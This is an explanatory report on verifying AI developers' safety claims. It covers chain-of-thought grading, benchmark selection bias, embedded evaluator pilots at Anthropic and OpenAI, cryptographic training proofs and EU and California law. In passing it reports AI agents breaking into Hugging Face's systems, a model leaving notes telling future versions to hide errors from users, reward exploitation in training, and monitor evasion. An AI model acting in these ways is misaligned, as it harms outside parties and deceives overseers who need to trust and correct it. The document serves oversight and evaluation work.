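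Penalising a model for what a monitor reads in its reasoning can hide a behaviour without removing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert staff, but its findings do not change the reward.

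A grader that can't see the model's reasoning may reward an attempt in which the model openly wrote that it was cheating. OpenAI recommends using both AI agents and people to clean up the training data, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

The separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning). OpenAI had accidentally included the reasoning of several recent models in the input to graders during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI discovered the mistake after building a system that searches training runs for it. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

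OpenAI found that letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. Its score for how well monitors could detect misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and found no difference in that score.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that a large effect was unlikely, but thought the evidence could not rule out a smaller one that mattered. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case even 1.5% of it would be 150 billion tokens of training. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

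A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It measures how well monitors work during training and before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Those measurements would also suffer from selection bias if the company used them to choose a checkpoint and then reported that checkpoint's score.

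### Ways to keep measurement separate from training

A developer can remove selection bias by testing the winner again on new questions, as with prompts. With 1,000 questions, it could compare all 27 versions on the first 500 and use the rest only to report the winner's score. That score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of the 1.4 that all 1,000 questions would give. The developer also has to avoid reusing the second set. If it dislikes the result, trains the model further and tests it on that set again, it is using the set to choose. Splitting the questions also does not help if the training data resembles the test, since that raises scores on both halves.

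Secret tests make it harder to create such data, but they require outsiders to write the questions and keep them from the developer. It is hard to run the test without revealing it, because prompts for a closed model normally pass through the developer's servers. The testers need either an agreement that the developer will not keep the prompts or a copy of the model on a computer the developer can't monitor. They also have to limit how many versions a developer may submit, or the developer can again choose the one that scored highest by luck. Saxon and colleagues note that models overfit even to hidden test sets if the questions stay the same. Secrecy can also hide mistakes in a test. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks, which they could not have done with a secret test.

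Questions written after training ends cannot have influenced that training. A developer's own staff can write them, but they may favour the kinds of question they prepared the model for. Outsiders who don't know the training data are less likely to do this. Writing new questions takes experts' time and can delay a release. A new test may also be harder or easier than the last one, so comparing models fairly means running the older ones on it too. A developer that knows the format in advance can still train for it, and once it has seen the questions, they are no longer new for its next model.

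A record of every test run lets readers allow for selection, though it doesn't prevent it. Someone who knows that a score was the best of 27 can estimate how much of it might be luck. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every result permanently, including those for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. If a company tested only three equally good versions in total, rather than 27, the best score would exceed their true score by an average of 0.85 standard errors instead of 2.0. Publishing everything would give competitors information about unfinished models, and Arena says its policy has always been to publish results only for models available to the public.

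A developer can keep these records itself, but outsiders then have to trust that the records are complete. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts of its agents' work, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. Such storage could also protect a log of test runs from later changes, though it would not show whether someone had left a run out.

The log also needs to include changes made to training after a test result, such as new data or a different reward. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed on 16 November 2026 to give Apollo checkpoints and records of training interventions. Apollo will use them to examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developer.

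## Whether outsiders can check the developer's figures

An outsider who doubts a developer's log of test runs has the same reasons to doubt its other figures. Suppose a company reports that its training data contained none of a test's questions, that its model cheats in 2.5% of training rollouts, and that its base model has a log-perplexity of 0.76. Only the company has the data, the rollouts and the base model needed to check these numbers, and it benefits if they look good.

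This is a problem even if nobody lies. The estimated rate of cheating depends heavily on the classifier's false-alarm rate, and an employee who hopes to release the model may choose a favourable sample for measuring false alarms without noticing. A developer can also benefit from a worse figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes that developers will agree to common limits on log-perplexity, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A developer close to such a limit could make its figure worse by choosing text that is harder to predict.

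### What each level of access supports

Under the European Union's code of practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and believe that each matches one of the code's descriptions of appropriate access. The last column shows the levels applied to a test for a dangerous ability.

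| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Description in the EU code | What an evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | The model has the ability, if prompting brings it out |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | How the result changes with better elicitation, and what the company's own tests missed |
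| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "Other more innovative processes" | A more reliable upper estimate, using activations and further training |

Charnock and colleagues suggest the second level of access for a release with a significant jump in capability, and the third when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They accept that deeper access has risks. An evaluator can work out some details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and one who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each evaluator opened would reduce these risks.

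These levels describe what the evaluator can examine, but an evaluator with full white-box access might still have the wrong model, or a false account of how the company trained it. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive. Brundage and colleagues address this by proposing four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

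A company might claim that contamination did not raise its model's score of 70%. At the first assurance level, the auditor can report that the company claims to have searched its training data. At the second, the auditor can search part of the data and read some of the logs. At the third, the auditor can search all the data and check from the logs that this was the data the company used. Only at the fourth could the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, since a finding about one version of a system may be wrong within days.

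### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Before autumn 2026, even well-known evaluators often worked from outside the developer and under restrictive terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its June post evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final checkpoint and a version it called "railfree", and read the model's raw reasoning. Its list of what OpenAI provided does not include training data, training rollouts or earlier checkpoints.

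In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the developer with an employee's access, and it hoped to do this kind of work itself.

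Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such an arrangement in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Like Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic wants outsiders to examine material it can't publish, such as information about compute and training, and to publish their conclusions.

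Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

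METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly if it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

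METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators CNA places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can dispute | None named |
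| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

A finding from the first tier is weaker evidence than one from the third, even if the evaluators are equally good. Readers of a favourable first-tier review can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

The ban on architectural details could also keep METR from checking training compute with the usual formula, which requires the number of parameters. If Anthropic counts that number as architecture, METR would have to rely on records of chip use instead.

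Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

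Random sampling answers part of this objection. If reading a rollout takes five minutes, reading 1,000 takes about 83 hours. If none of them shows the behaviour, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, no matter how many million rollouts the company holds. Six people can therefore check a claim about common behaviour. But a sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of including even one case of behaviour as rare as the reckless acts that Anthropic found in 0.025% of Mythos 5's rollouts. To check claims about behaviour that rare, they need a classifier. If they use Anthropic's, they have to measure its errors themselves, or they will miss the same cases it does.

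### OpenAI's four pilots

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They cover different subjects and come with different material.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
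| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and of rollouts from training and testing, with monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, transcripts from earlier runs, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Internal models and systems, in terms the two companies have not spelled out |

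Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious as a piece of measurement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims they will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts at provocation do not bring out subversion.
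- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The first claim depends most directly on training records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, again citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will receive results from reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards. Apollo could therefore compare the average reward of attempts that evaded a safeguard with that of other attempts at the same task. If the evading attempts received higher rewards on average, training favoured evasion, whatever OpenAI intended. The comparison needs enough examples of evasion to average, and OpenAI would have to include the tasks in which they occurred.

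Evidence for the other claims will be less direct. If testers fail to provoke subversion, their result is only a lower bound, as with any ability they fail to elicit. A sample of internal conversations that contains no attempts can show that attempts are rare, but not that there were none. To find out whether monitors would detect subversive reasoning, Apollo needs known examples of it. Some real ones may exist, since OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo could also use reference models.

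OpenAI has limited the work to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

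Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the main reason to put evaluators inside companies is to learn what models do before release. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see those results. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, may take place in early 2027.

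METR's agreement lets it set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only within the one training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

### Whether the terms are good enough

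In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that the assessors cannot read employees' Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who could tell them what they are missing (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

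Mowshowitz reports similar objections from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They had been closely involved in an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. They argue that the structure of the pilots makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. All three have a dispute with the company, but they also know which records exist and which of them a narrow scope would leave out.

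OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company says its rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independent work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a wrong number in a safety report.

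The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. However, the access evaluators need depends on what they are measuring. METR can estimate how often a model cheated in a given training run without access to Slack, as long as it can draw its own random sample of the rollouts. If OpenAI draws the sample, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how OpenAI selected it. To discover a problem that nobody has defined yet, evaluators need to talk to employees and read records that nobody selected for them.

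Time is also short. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began with two days on site and ended with six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four months should allow much more checking by hand, but a training run also produces far more material than a single incident.

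On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo considered the access OpenAI gave it too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. Apollo still planned to publish its reports, and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun. Apollo's public statement that its access was inadequate is itself a useful result, and Apollo could make it only because its agreement allowed it to describe such limits.

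An evaluator's independence depends on money as well as access. In both programmes, the company chooses its evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but readers of its findings would want to know about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

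### Checks that reveal less

Some of the conflict over access would disappear if outsiders could check a figure without seeing the material behind it. Cryptography and secure hardware allow this for a few kinds of claim.

The simplest option is to run the outsider's test on the developer's machines. METR did a version of this in June by sending its tasks through OpenAI's API. OpenAI didn't have to share the weights, but its servers received the tasks, and METR had to trust that it was testing the model OpenAI had named.

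The developer and tester can remove both weaknesses by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the encrypted weights and the tester the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the model, releases only the score, and signs a statement identifying the program and files it used. The result proves that a particular file of weights got a particular score on a particular test, but not that customers use the same weights or that the training data was free of similar questions. Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip. Trask and colleagues explored enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024, but Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely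 on them at scale.

A developer can let outsiders check its claims about training data by committing to the data in advance. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short number, and changing a single letter gives a completely different number. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash before training and keeps the data secret. An auditor who later examines the data can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer has not changed the data since publishing the hash.

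Hashing a training dataset takes little compute. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and a single processor working at one gigabyte a second would hash it in about 17 hours. The developer can also hash each document separately, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains, which takes 30 rounds for a billion documents. The developer can then prove that a document belonged to the collection by revealing it along with 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of extra data. An auditor who picks documents at random would know that the developer had not replaced them with cleaner ones.

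The hash would also give outsiders a firm date for the data, since a committed dataset cannot contain test questions written later. But the hash does not show that the developer trained on that dataset, or only on that dataset. A developer could commit to a dataset without the test questions and then add them during training.

To rule that out, an auditor needs evidence that a given training run produced a given model. One way to get it is to repeat parts of the run. The developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during training and commits to their hashes, the seed and the exact order of the data. The auditor chooses some intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, they start from the earlier checkpoint, train on the listed data and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

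Repeating 20 of 1,000 training intervals, chosen at random, takes 2% of the original compute. For a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that is 2 × 10²³, nearly nine times the compute used to train each model in *Deep Ignorance*. If the developer falsified 100 of the intervals, the auditor has about an 88% chance of choosing at least one of them. If the developer slipped test questions into only one interval, the chance is 2%. Random repetition is much better at detecting widespread falsification than one small addition, though a small addition can be enough to raise a score. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing more intervals near the end, where added text tends to leave a stronger trace.

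The repeated intervals also won't match exactly. Large training runs spread additions across many chips, and small differences in the order of those additions change how the numbers are rounded. The auditor therefore has to accept results that are only close, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Jia and colleagues tried a method like this, called "proof-of-learning", on image classifiers in 2021, and other researchers soon found ways to forge its proofs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added a test based on memorisation and tried it on small language models. A model tends to predict the text it trained on most recently a little better than other text, so the auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have just used.

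A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove mathematically that it carried out a stated calculation correctly on the committed data, without revealing any of the data or weights. Anyone can verify the proof, but producing it takes far more work than the calculation itself. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, although verifying the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 25,000 hours, for a model thousands of times smaller than the leading language models.

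None of these methods can show that the developer didn't also train other models. A company could prove in full how it produced its released model and still have chosen that model from 27 because it happened to score highest. To detect this, auditors would need evidence about everything the company's chips were doing, which belongs to the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe.

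### What the law requires

European law goes further than American state law in requiring developers to measure and document their training. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the compute and time used in training and the type and origin of the data, and give it to regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents.

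The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. None of the private evaluators has this power, and a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine. The Act does not require regular outside audits, but companies that sign the code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Exceptions include models similar to another already shown to be safe and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

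California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and state honestly how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire an auditor. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using models internally. The act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

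OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risk assessment, security, incident response and outside expert advice, among other subjects (OpenAI, 2026). The public can compare a company's conduct with the procedures stated in such a framework, but checking a particular measurement requires the data behind it. Neither law requires a developer to publish its log-perplexity, to report how much scores vary between training runs, or to let an independent evaluator choose rollouts at random.

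The embedded evaluators therefore have access mostly because the companies promised it. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An evaluator who thinks a company has broken that pledge can complain publicly or leave.

A court has stronger powers than the assessors, because OpenAI cannot confine a lawsuit to one training run or choose which employees give evidence. California sued OpenAI in the week that the company announced its four pilots, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain internal records that the assessors never see, though the court may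 keep much of the material confidential and could take years to decide.
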